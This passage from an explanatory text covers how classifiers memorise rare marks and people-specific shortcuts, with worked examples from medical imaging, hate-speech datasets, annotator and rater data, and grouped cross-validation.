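Here R is the average gap between the correct output for a positive example, 1, and the output that the core feature produces alone. (The formula comes from solving their equations afresh, because the printed solution has the length of the mark in two places where the length of the core feature belongs.)

The effect is zero when γ is zero, and it reaches half its maximum when γ = 2v/B. If B is 2,000 times v, this happens when one positive example in 1,000 carries the mark. If the mark has no noise and there is no weight decay, v is zero, and any share above zero produces the full effect. This jump is the extreme form of what Yang and colleagues call a phase transition. With any noise, the effect rises steeply but continuously.

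The formula also implies that the mark can account only for the part of the label that the core feature leaves unexplained, so the mark would get no weight if the core feature explained every label exactly. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the analysis applies to neural networks, but it matches the early rise in their experiments.

### One name on one X-ray

In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) studied marks that occur in exactly one training image. In their medical example, they wrote the invented name "JOHN" in the corner of one chest X-ray and put a black rectangle over the same spot in all the others. This imitates a hospital that removes patients' names from its images but misses one.

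Their M score is an average change in probability, where the spurious score is a share of images:

M = average of [P(y | image with the mark) − P(y | same image without it)]

The label y is that of the marked training image, and M runs from −1 to 1. The calculation depends on what the tester has:

- In the white-box setting, the tester has the training data and knows y, and averages over the training images with that label.
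- In the grey-box setting, the tester has the training data but doesn't know y, so calculates the score for every label and takes the highest.
- In the black-box setting, the tester has neither, so uses unrelated images and again takes the highest score.

In all three settings the tester must know what the mark looks like and be able to read the network's probabilities.

The black-box score can't be interpreted without a comparison. The probabilities for an image add up to 1, so the average changes for all the labels add up to zero, and the largest of them can't be negative. Any patch that changes the average probabilities will therefore produce a positive score, whether or not it was in the training data.

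*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022) compared the effect of a letter that had appeared in one training image with that of random patches of the same size. In the strongest of 100 white-box cases on handwritten digits, the label's average probability was 0.50 with the letter and 0.44 with random patches. In some other cases the random patches had the larger effect.

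For the 2023 experiments, Hartley and colleagues counted a network as having memorised the mark if the rise in probability was statistically significant.

| Images | Network | Training runs | Runs that memorised the mark | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Small convolutional network | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| Celebrity faces | ResNet18 | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
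| Chest X-rays | DenseNet121 | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

On the X-rays, six networks in ten passed the significance test, but the average rise was less than one percentage point, which would rarely alter a diagnosis. Hartley and colleagues' heat maps for these networks look more alarming, because they centre on the name when it is present and on the patient's body when it is not. But a heat map only shows which part of the image contributed to an answer, not how much the answer would change without it.

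The runs for each row used different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. If one trained network doesn't use the mark, that doesn't show the dataset is safe, because the next training run may produce a network that does.

The rule learned from one example was also narrow. On CIFAR-10, removing a single pixel from the mark changed the score significantly. A network that had memorised "JOHN" might react to the same name in the same typeface on another patient's X-ray, but perhaps not in different lettering.

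### When a mark stands out

Hartley and colleagues used a simpler task to find out why networks memorise some unique marks and not others. Two classes of points formed interlocking crescents on a plane, and each point had a third coordinate unrelated to its class. One training point had the value 1 in that coordinate. When every other point had the value 0 there, 82.6% of 500 networks memorised that point, compared with 41.4% when the other points had random values.

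They call the first case a rare concept, meaning that the marked example is the only one that varies in that respect. On X-rays, the concept might be "a name in the corner". A particular name should be less likely to become a cue if many images show different names than if it is the only name in the collection. A clean-up that misses one name could therefore make that name easier to memorise.

A record with an unusual mark can be ordinary in every other way. Hartley and Tsaftaris estimated how strongly training on an image affected the network's answer for that image. Adding a letter to the least influential digit in the collection raised its estimate from almost zero to 75,000, while the most influential digit without a letter had an estimate of 66,000. A developer who checks only unusual-looking cases could miss an otherwise typical case that has an unusual stamp.

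### Which precautions help

Weight decay penalises large weights, and in the linear model this affects rare marks most. In an invented example, the core feature has length 1 and variance 1, while the mark has length 1 and variance 0.0005 and appears in one of every 1,000 positive examples. Without weight decay, the mark raises the output by 0.25. Weight decay of 0.0095 reduces this to 0.024, but reduces the core feature's contribution only from 0.500 to 0.498. Adding random noise of variance 0.0095 to the training inputs produces the same weights.

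In neural networks, Yang and colleagues found that both methods lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on marked images, with little loss of ordinary accuracy when their strength was well chosen. Neither removed the effect completely. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step, did not reduce the effect without lowering accuracy.

Hartley and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that common precautions against overfitting do not significantly reduce memorisation. They trained networks with dropout, data augmentation, weight decay or batch normalisation. On clothing images, the highest M in ten runs ranged from 0.011 to 0.190. However, they did not report comparable figures for networks without these precautions, so their results show that memorisation still occurs with the precautions, but not whether the precautions reduce it.

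Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each image, may make the problem worse. In Hartley and Tsaftaris's experiments, it raised the average memorisation score on CIFAR-10 from 0.018 to 0.13, on a differently defined scale. They suggest that each altered copy acts as another example of the mark. Stopping training early doesn't reliably help either, because about 40% of networks on the crescent task had memorised the odd point after one pass through the data.

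A developer who discovers the marked records after training cannot fix the model just by deleting them and continuing to train. Yang and colleagues trained their networks for the same length of time again without the marked images, and the spurious scores stayed about the same.

### When learning from one example is useful

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that preventing a classifier from learning anything from a single example can reduce its accuracy, because many kinds of case are each rare but common taken together. According to Hartley and Tsaftaris's summary of the finding, networks can come close to the best possible accuracy on such data when they memorise rare, atypical examples. The memorised examples then strongly influence the answers for similar test images.

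Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of all X-rays belong to 2,000 rare kinds, each making up one X-ray in 10,000, and that knowing the label of one kind doesn't help predict the label of another. In a random training set of 10,000 X-rays, about 736 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and those 736 kinds will make up about 7.4% of new X-rays. A classifier that learns nothing from single examples must guess the labels of those X-rays, which lowers its accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points if there are two equally likely labels.

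This benefit exists only if the rare case appears again with the same label. Another patient with the same unusual fracture will also be labeled as having a fracture, but another patient called John may be healthy. If one training X-ray shows both the fracture and the name, either would fit the label, and the image contains no information about which one the network should use. Feldman's argument therefore supports learning from rare cases, but not relying on every feature in them.

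### A provable limit on one person's influence

Weight decay and noise come with no guarantee. Differential privacy does. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible trained models,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

A common variant adds a very small constant, δ, to the right-hand side. S could be the set of all models that favour "Tony Blair" whenever the background is pink. If 1% of training runs would produce such a model without Blair's photograph, at most 1.28% would do so with it when ε is 0.25, and at most 2.7% when ε is 1. Leino and Fredrikson mention that Apple used values of ε as high as 16 in 2017. At that level e^ε is almost nine million, so the inequality guarantees nothing in this example.

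The guarantee is weaker for someone with many records if it covers each record rather than each person. If D and D′ differ in only one record, the factor for someone with k records is e^(kε). With an ε of 0.25, the factor for the employee with 60 blue forms is e^15, or more than three million. A developer who wants to limit that employee's influence has to treat all 60 claims as one unit. Even then, the guarantee doesn't limit the influence of a habit that many people share.

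Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the gradient from each example and adding random noise to every training step, which tends to lower accuracy. In Leino and Fredrikson's experiments, accuracy on faces fell from 84% to 46% with ε at 16 and to 12% with ε at 1. On German credit records, accuracy fell only from 70% to 66% with ε at 1.

These figures probably overstate how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. The face data covered five people, so 12% accuracy is worse than guessing, which suggests that training had failed. The researchers varied only the amount of noise and took the other settings from existing rules of thumb. To lose less accuracy, they suggest pretraining on public data and applying differential privacy only when training the last layers on private data.

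Limiting what a model can learn from one person restricts what it learns from useful rare cases as well as from accidental marks, and better tuning cannot remove this drawback.

### Telling a remembered patient from medical knowledge

Testers usually cannot plant a mark and retrain a large pretrained model. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) instead tested a finished model, EHRMamba2, which continues a patient's record by generating codes for diagnoses, tests and drugs. They had to distinguish medical knowledge from recall of a particular patient, which can look alike. A model is using medical knowledge if it infers tuberculosis from weight loss and a cough, but it is recalling a patient if it infers tuberculosis from high blood pressure and knee pain because one patient in the training data had all three.

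Researchers gave a model part of a real patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and generated many continuations. They flagged a record if more than 30% of its continuations contained the diagnosis. They flagged no records when the model was given only the patient's age. When it was given 50 codes, they flagged 23 records for infectious disease, 162 for substance abuse and 202 for mental health, and between 41% and 72% of these predictions were right.

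A correct prediction can still come from general knowledge. One flagged record contained a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reason to suspect HIV. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues thought this record contained too little information to support the diagnosis, but falls may be a general sign of heavy drinking.

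To distinguish memorisation from a general pattern, the researchers changed a detail that helps identify the patient, such as age, and left the rest of the record alone. If a small change makes the predicted diagnosis disappear, the model has probably memorised the individual. In their two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which points to a general pattern. The predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell for older patients, but that alone is not a sign of memorisation, because real risks change with age too. A sharp peak at the patient's exact age would suggest memorisation more strongly than a gradual change would.

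They also gave the model an age and a code that occurs only once in the training data. Two such codes, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode, led to worrying predictions. Both codes imply the sensitive category that the model predicted, so general knowledge could explain these cases too.

All of these tests check for leaks of information about the patient in the training data. To test whether the model also applies that patient's history to other people, a tester could add the rare code to other patients' records and measure how much the predicted diagnoses change, as the spurious score does for images. This works only for a cue the tester already suspects, and finding unknown cues requires a wider search.

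## Check whose records and whose labels the data contain

Before training anything, a developer can often find signs of a shortcut that comes from one person. The check is mostly counting, once the developer knows who supplied each record and, if somebody else wrote or judged the example, who that annotator was.

### Four checks before training

- Records per person: list how many records each person supplied, from the most to the fewest, and note the median.
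- Share of each class: for every label, divide each person's records with that label by all the records with that label.
- Label variation: among people with at least two records, count how many have the same label on all of them.
- Identity-only baseline: score a rule that sees nothing but the person's name, and answers with that person's most common label in the training set.

Suppose 94 other employees in the expense archive filed ten claims each, and 20 of them had one fraudulent claim among the ten. The employee with the blue forms filed 60 claims against a median of ten, but that employee's 75% share of the fraudulent claims is a clearer warning.

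If a dataset has too many people to review each person's share, the effective number of contributors to a class can summarise the shares. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and it equals the actual number of contributors when everybody contributes equally. Here 21 employees committed fraud, but the effective number is 1/(0.75² + 20 × 0.0125²), or about 1.8.

Label variation needs a comparison with chance. Of the 94 employees with ten claims, 74 (79%) have only honest ones. Since 92% of all claims are honest, shuffling the labels at random would still leave about 43% of these employees with a single label (0.92 to the tenth power). Chance could not plausibly produce the other employee's 60 fraudulent claims in a row.

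The identity-only baseline flags only that employee, so it scores the same as the blue-form rule. If a classifier only matches this baseline on a random split, the result is no evidence that it can do more than recognise people.

For numerical outcomes, the baseline is each person's own average. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) reviewed studies of algorithms that monitor mental wellbeing, for example from phone data. About 77% of the literature used comparisons that ignored the patient's usual state, although that state alone can explain over 80% of the variance in some measures of mood. An algorithm could therefore achieve a strong correlation across patients without detecting a change in any patient's mood.

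The baseline also has to suit the test. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, which covers health studies run through phone apps, recommends separate baselines for tests that consider users when splitting the data and tests that don't. One candidate baseline predicts that a person's next value will equal their last. It is hard to beat for someone whose stress barely changes from week to week, but it can't be used for someone with no earlier record.

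None of these checks can prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because a person who accounts for only a tiny share of every class can still supply a rare mark that shifts a model's answers.

### Two users who wrote most of the hate speech

Waseem and Hovy's dataset of 2016 shows what happens when nobody makes these counts. It consists of about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither, and it became one of the most popular datasets for training hate-speech detectors. When Arango and colleagues downloaded it in late 2018, 14,949 tweets remained, from 1,590 users. Only eight users had written all the racist tweets, and one of them had written 96%. The sexist tweets came from 491 users, one of whom had written 44%. (Elsewhere the paper gives these two shares as more than 90% and 40%.)

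Arango and colleagues imagined a rule that labels tweets only by who wrote them. It labels every tweet by the first of these two users racist, every tweet by the second sexist, and all other tweets neither. They put its F1 at 87%.

The class sizes explain this score. The dataset had 1,851 racist tweets, 2,988 sexist ones and 10,110 others. If the two users wrote nothing outside their own class, the rule's F1 is 98% for racism, 61% for sexism and 92% for the rest. The average is 84%, or 87% when weighted by class size. Either would have looked respectable in a paper about language, although the rule doesn't use the wording of any tweet.

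Two published models had done better than that, with F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Arango and colleagues reproduced both scores and found that each depended partly on a test-set leak unrelated to users. Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) trained their model's numerical representations of words on all the labelled tweets, including those in the test set. Agrawal and Awekar (2018) tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of one tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. With 15% of the data in the test set, each hateful tweet had a 38% chance of this (1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³).

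Arango and colleagues first corrected these leaks. They then split the data so that no user appeared in both sets, and averaged the results over three such splits.

| Macro F1 | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Leak corrected, split by tweet | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Leak corrected, no shared users | 43.9% | 34.9% |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, counting each class equally. The last row merges racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. In two of the three divisions, hateful tweets also made up more than half of the test set, which lowers the macro F1 of a model that rarely labels tweets as hateful.

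Recall is a safer comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix of classes in the test set. When the data were split by tweet, the first model found 64% of racist tweets and 48% of sexist ones, and the second found 81% and 77%. When the tweets came from new users, the first model found 15.4% of hateful ones and the second found 3.5%. A model that never flagged anything would have had a macro F1 of about 32%, so the second model had learned almost nothing that applied to new users.

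### What rebalancing achieved

Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. A few users still dominated the hateful class, so they added hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection, under the same limit. The final dataset had 7,006 tweets, of which 2,920 were hateful.

With no shared users, the two models now had macro F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8%. Arango and colleagues also tested them on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. F1 for the hateful class rose from 21.1% to 52.8% for one model and from 21.6% to 62.3% for the other, although the new training set was half the size of the old one.

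These gains are less impressive than they look. About 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, so a program that flags every tweet as hateful would get an F1 of 59% for the hateful class. After the rebalancing, both models flagged far more tweets, and their accuracy fell from 61% to 52% for one model and from 60% to 55% for the other. Macro F1, which counts both classes, rose only from 47.5% to 51.6% for the first model and from 47.2% to 54.1% for the second.

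The experiment also can't show which change helped. Nearly half of the hateful tweets in the new dataset came from Davidson and colleagues, and the share of hateful tweets in the training data rose from 32% to 42%. Limiting the records per person may well be a good fix, but testing it would require a version of the dataset with the limit but without the new tweets.

The original dataset has become harder to check. When Chaudhry and Lease collected it again for a 2020 paper, they found about 10,000 tweets, including only six of the 1,851 racist ones. A class can disappear from a dataset when the account that wrote nearly all of it disappears.

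### When a person's history is a fair input

Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, agree that a dataset should contain hate speech from many users, but disagree that a detector should ignore who is writing. People who have posted hate speech often do so again, and a social media company already has their earlier posts. Chaudhry and Lease took the corrected model of Badjatiya and colleagues and added an average of up to 20 of the author's latest tweets to its input.

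| Macro F1 without and with the author's recent tweets | Split by tweet | Split by user |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3%, 87.6% | 61.1%, 63.6% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9%, 70.0% | 68.8%, 68.6% |
| Arango and colleagues' combined set | 82.0%, 84.6% | 75.7%, 76.1% |

Most of the benefit of adding an author's recent tweets appears when the same users are in both the training and test sets. Each author's tweets all come with the same recent tweets, so a model can use these to identify the author and assign the label it learned for that author. Only the split by user tests whether a history of hateful posts helps classify tweets by people who weren't in the training data. With that split, the gain was 2.5 points on one dataset and close to zero on the others. The recent tweets were also not always older than the tweet being classified, as they would have to be in practice.

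Better evidence for using personal data comes from models that will keep serving the same people. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* compared a general model with models fitted to each person, using data from 39 college students. The general model did no better than chance, scoring 0.99 where chance is 1. The personal models averaged 1.17, a small but statistically significant improvement. The improvement was uneven, since most of the 31 students in the larger of two groups had scores near chance.

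So a classifier can fairly use information about a person if that information will be available at the time of the decision and affects only decisions about that person. An expense office, for example, might reasonably give its classifier the number of frauds an employee has already committed. Those frauds would count only against that employee, whereas the blue-form rule counts against anyone who uses the same form.

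A fair input can still have unfair effects. Chaudhry and Lease ask whether someone who has stopped posting hate speech would always be judged by their old profile, and they suggest giving older tweets less weight or using only recent ones.

### Recovering missing identities

All of these checks require a link between records and people, which many public datasets lack. Owners sometimes supply it on request. Davidson and colleagues told Arango and colleagues which tweets came from the same user, but the SemEval organisers declined, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language rather than users. Arango and colleagues suggest that owners should at least disclose whether a large part of the data comes from the same people.

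A developer can sometimes reconstruct the link between records and patients from an older copy of the data. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, did this for public collections of brain scans, on which papers routinely report more than 98% accuracy at classifying tumours. The most widely used, the Nickparvar collection, has no patient identifiers, but it merges three older collections, one of which is still on the research repository figshare with an anonymous patient number for every image.

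To match scans, Vangala and colleagues reduced every image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, subtracted the mean, and scaled the result to unit length. Multiplying two such images pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives their correlation, which changes little if one of them is brightened, resized or recompressed. They treated two images with a correlation of at least 0.98 as the same scan and copied the patient number from one to the other. They also compared the training and test sets this way to find near-copies, and repeated everything on a second collection, SARTAJ.

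| | Nickparvar | SARTAJ |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,600 | 394 |
| With a near-copy in the training set | 460 (28.8%) | 259 (65.7%) |
| Traced to a patient | 201 (12.6%) | 28 (7.1%) |
| Traced, and the patient has another image in the training set | 192 (95.5% of those traced) | 28 (100% of those traced) |

The figshare collection contains 3,064 images from only 233 patients, about 13 each, so randomly splitting the images almost guarantees that the training and test sets share patients. If a fifth of the images go into the test set, the chance that a patient with one image there has the other 12 there too is about four in a billion (0.2¹²).

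The 95.5% figure applies only to the images that Vangala and colleagues could trace. Across the whole Nickparvar test set, the proven overlap is 12%, and the true overlap is unknown because the other two source collections have no patient numbers. The matching also seems to miss many images. According to the collection's documentation, the test images of gliomas (a type of brain tumour) came from figshare, but only 98 of the 400 were matched.

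Anyone who repeats this should test the matcher on data where the answer is known. A standard image fingerprint (a 64-bit perceptual hash) flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates, because scans of the same body part look alike at low resolution. The correlation method flagged none. Missed duplicates are easier to overlook than false matches. The figshare images are stored with rows and columns swapped, and a program that doesn't swap them back will find no matches, so the dataset will appear clean even if it contains duplicates.

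The test score would not have revealed any of this. Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network, and when they removed the 460 near-copies from the test set, balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) rose by 0.009 on average. Removing near-copies still leaves the same patients in both the training and test sets, because neighbouring slices of one tumour are different images.

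They also built a baseline to capture each image's source, using only file properties such as size, dimensions and compression settings. It distinguished scans with tumours from scans without at a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet-50 and 0.989 for the best network. The scans without tumours came from a different collection, so a file's origin largely predicted whether the scan showed a tumour. The networks receive only resized pixels, but these may contain other traces of a scan's source. Such a baseline takes minutes to run and is worth running on any dataset that merges several sources, even if the patients' identities cannot be recovered.

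### Annotators who write the examples

The same counts are useful for annotators who write the examples. Geva and colleagues tested BERT on two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and on MNLI, and found that the effect of the annotators' habits varied widely across the three.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
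| Accuracy without and with the identifier | 52.2%, 56.4% | 53.6%, 55.3% | 82.9%, 84.5% |
| F1 for recognising the most productive writers | 0.8 for the top writer | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Change in accuracy on five new writers, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The gain from the identifier on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant. The last row covers five groups of five new writers for each dataset, compared with random test sets of the same size. For OpenBookQA these sets had only about 40 to 130 questions, so no single figure is precise, but accuracy fell for all five groups.

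If BERT's accuracy falls on a new writer's examples, it may have relied on the habits of the writers in its training data, or the new examples may simply be harder. To tell which, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of one writer's examples into the training set and removed others to keep its size constant. If the examples were just harder, training on a few of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for each of the five most productive writers. On MNLI it hardly changed, which suggests the new writers' examples were harder.

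This check is easy enough to run during data collection, when a developer can still recruit more writers. A jump in accuracy may reflect more than style, because a writer who returns to the same subjects also gives the model relevant facts.

### Giving each annotator a separate representation

Other annotators only judge texts that somebody else wrote. Their habits affect the labels but not the text, so a model with no information about the annotator can learn only a mixture of everyone's judgements. Some researchers include the annotator's identity in the model's input so that it can learn a common rule and how each person departs from it.

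Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gave each annotator and each label a vector of numbers that the model adjusts during training. They represented an annotator's tendencies by averaging the vectors of the labels that person had chosen on other examples. The model adds the annotator's vector and this average to its representation of the text, with weights that depend on the text. One of their baselines always predicts the annotator's most frequent label, which is the identity-only baseline applied to annotators.

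On a dataset of sentiment judgements by 1,481 people, the two vectors together raised BERT's accuracy at predicting individual labels from 47.1% to 64.6%. For annotators absent from training, they lowered it from 43.9% to 37.9%. On four other datasets with many annotators, the vectors made little difference for new annotators. So the extra accuracy came from information about particular annotators and did not carry over to others.

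Removing names may not prevent a model from learning who the annotators are. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on judgements of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment from about 2,600 annotators. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions slightly, and adding an identifier improved them much more. Neither improved predictions for annotators who were not in the training data.

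The small gain from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data. Predictions for people who shared a common combination did not consistently improve. The model apparently used the combination as an identifier and learned little about how, say, older women judge politeness. A developer who deletes names should therefore also count how many people share each combination of the remaining attributes.

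### Raters in preference data

Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. If r is the reward model's score, the usual assumption is

P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

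The formula has no term for the rater. It assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

A dominant rater can therefore shift the scores for everybody. For example, if one rater supplies 30% of the comparisons and chooses the longer answer 90% of the time, while the others choose it half the time, the longer answer wins 62% of comparisons overall (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5). A reward model that can't distinguish between the raters will learn to score longer answers about 0.5 higher, even though 70% of the comparisons came from people with no preference for longer answers.

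How likely this is depends on the dataset. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used comparisons of Reddit post summaries and dropped people with fewer than 50 annotations, which left 40 raters with about 3,750 comparisons each. From PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, it kept 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each, so no single person could have much influence through volume. Outsiders can't count how many comparisons each rater supplied to Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data because, as *PEARL* (2026) notes, the data don't identify the raters.

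*PEARL* found that average ratings varied across 1,395 PRISM users, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. But differences between raters don't necessarily reflect stable habits. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each person gave on pairs of similar prompts, and the median PRISM rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs. Some of what looks like a personal preference is probably noise, which a large dataset averages out.

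The closest test of what reward models absorb is by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained a small language model as a reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and one they call Community. Every comparison was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five, and all of a user's comparisons stayed together. For each comparison they then measured

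memorisation = average P(correct) when trained on it − average P(correct) when not

and looked for features that predicted a large difference.

In PRISM, information about the user only modestly predicted memorisation. Among the highlighted features, the strongest influence was which chatbot had written the answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of particular chatbots and had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a less popular one.

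In Community, user information was the second most important group of features. Most of its effect came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these users' preferences much worse when none of them were in the training data. These users didn't differ from the rest in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences.

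That is evidence about a group, not one rater's habits. Memorisation also varied much more among one user's comparisons than between users, which suggests that individual identity played a limited part in these two datasets. As far as the published averages show, neither dataset is dominated by a few people. The analysis found associations, not causes. A direct test would be to remove one prolific rater's comparisons, retrain the reward model, and measure how its scores change on everyone else's comparisons.

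There is firmer evidence that reward models exaggerate habits that many raters share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one property of an answer at a time and found that preference models relied too heavily on length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Counting each rater's records would not reveal these biases, because no single rater is responsible for them.

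Disagreement among raters also doesn't show in a reward model's scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models separated two answers about as decisively when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's label. To find disagreement, a developer has to keep the individual labels and check them directly, or model the raters separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which all annotators share several basic reward functions but each has their own weights for combining them, so an unusual rater can be identified by unusual weights.

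Even one rater's habits may change with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements might shift in the same direction, and averaging over raters would not remove the shift. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and there is little public evidence so far about strain among people who rank chatbot answers. A company with both rater identifiers and timestamps could look for such a shift by comparing each rater's choices early and late in a long assignment.

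## Split the data so that no person is on both sides

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between record-wise and subject-wise splits with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each supplies ten measurements.

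A record-wise split puts measurements from the same person on both sides, so the classifier can learn that a speed of 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and it scores 100%. Under a subject-wise split, it has to judge the slow healthy person and the fast patient from other people's speeds. It gets both wrong, and its accuracy falls to about 50%. A clinic that wants to diagnose new patients needs the subject-wise accuracy.

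### Grouped cross-validation

When a dataset covers few people, a single test set is small. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by dividing them into several parts, called folds, and testing on each fold in turn. Grouped cross-validation divides people instead of records:

1. Give every record a person identifier, and merge identifiers that belong to the same person.
2. Divide the people at random into folds (five or ten is usual), with a similar share of each class in every fold where possible.
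3. Hold out one fold. Using only the other people's records, calculate the values that replace missing entries and the averages for scaling, select the features, and add any extra copies of a rare class.
4. Choose the model's settings, including when to stop training and the score above which it flags a case, by dividing the training people into inner folds, again by person.
5. Retrain with those settings on all the training people, and score the held-out fold once.
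6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every fold has been the test set.

Steps 3 and 4 matter because information about the test people can influence a model that never trains on their records. Scaling the data with their averages usually does little harm, but selecting features with their labels can produce a good score from noise. Suppose a dataset has 20 people, half of them ill, and 1,000 random yes-or-no features. About six features will match the diagnoses of at least 16 people by chance. A developer who picks one of these six and then splits the data by person will see an accuracy of at least 80% on the held-out people. If the developer selects the feature separately in each fold, the expected accuracy is 50%.

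Oversampling adds copies of rare cases, or artificial cases that blend existing ones. Agrawal and Awekar copied tweets before splitting their hate-speech data at random, so the same tweets ended up on both sides. Splitting by person keeps copies together, but a record blended from two people can carry one person's data into the other's fold. Oversampling the test fold also makes the rare class look more common than it is, which inflates precision.

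The inner folds also need to be grouped by person. If they are split by record instead, the developer will tend to choose the settings that best recognise individuals.

Many studies split by person but skip the inner folds, and use the test people to decide when to stop training. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, measured the effect by training more than 100,000 models on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. When they held out one person at a time and used that person's data to decide when to stop training, a fairly large network called DeepConvNet looked best at detecting disease, with a median accuracy across people of 100% for Parkinson's and 90.6% for Alzheimer's. When they used different people for that decision, scores fell and the smallest of the four networks did best,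 so skipping the inner folds had both inflated the scores and favoured the wrong model.

### The blue form under a subject-wise split

The 95 employees in the expense archive make five folds of 19. In four rounds, the employee with the blue forms is in the training set. The classifier learns that blue means fraud, but the test fold contains no blue forms, so the classifier flags nothing. In the other round, that employee is in the test fold, so the classifier trains only on white forms. It learns nothing about colour and misses all 60 of the employee's frauds.

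| | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-wise test | 60 of 80 | 0 of 920 | 98% | 75% |
| Subject-wise test | 0 of 80 | 0 of 920 | 92% | 0% |
| New claims, after all staff get the blue form | 10 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 50% | 50% |

The rule catches none of the 80 frauds under a subject-wise split, yet accuracy falls by only six points, to 92%, because most claims are honest. A developer who reports only accuracy could present this as a respectable result. The failure is obvious from the recall, or from comparing the rule with a program that never flags anything, which also scores 92% accuracy.

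Comparing accuracy across the folds gives another clue. If the other 20 frauds are spread evenly, four to a fold, accuracy is 73% in the fold with the blue forms (176 of 240 claims) and 98% in each of the others (186 of 190). When one fold differs this much from the rest, the developer should find out who is in it.

Neither test produces any false alarms, because no honest employee in the archive used a blue form. The company will probably deploy a final model trained on all 95 employees, and that model contains the rule, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the subject-wise result that the classifier is useless but harmless. *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a subject-wise test prevents a model from benefiting from such a shortcut during the test, but not from learning it in training.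 To predict the 490 false alarms, the developer would have to test the final model on honest claims with blue forms.

### How far record-wise tests overstate performance

Saeb and colleagues first compared the two splits on smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying, walking or using stairs, with about 343 records per person. With a record-wise split, the error was about 2% whether they used two people or all 30. With a subject-wise split, it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30. Everybody performed every activity, so a classifier could not score well just by recalling one label per person, but it could still learn how each person walks or climbs stairs.

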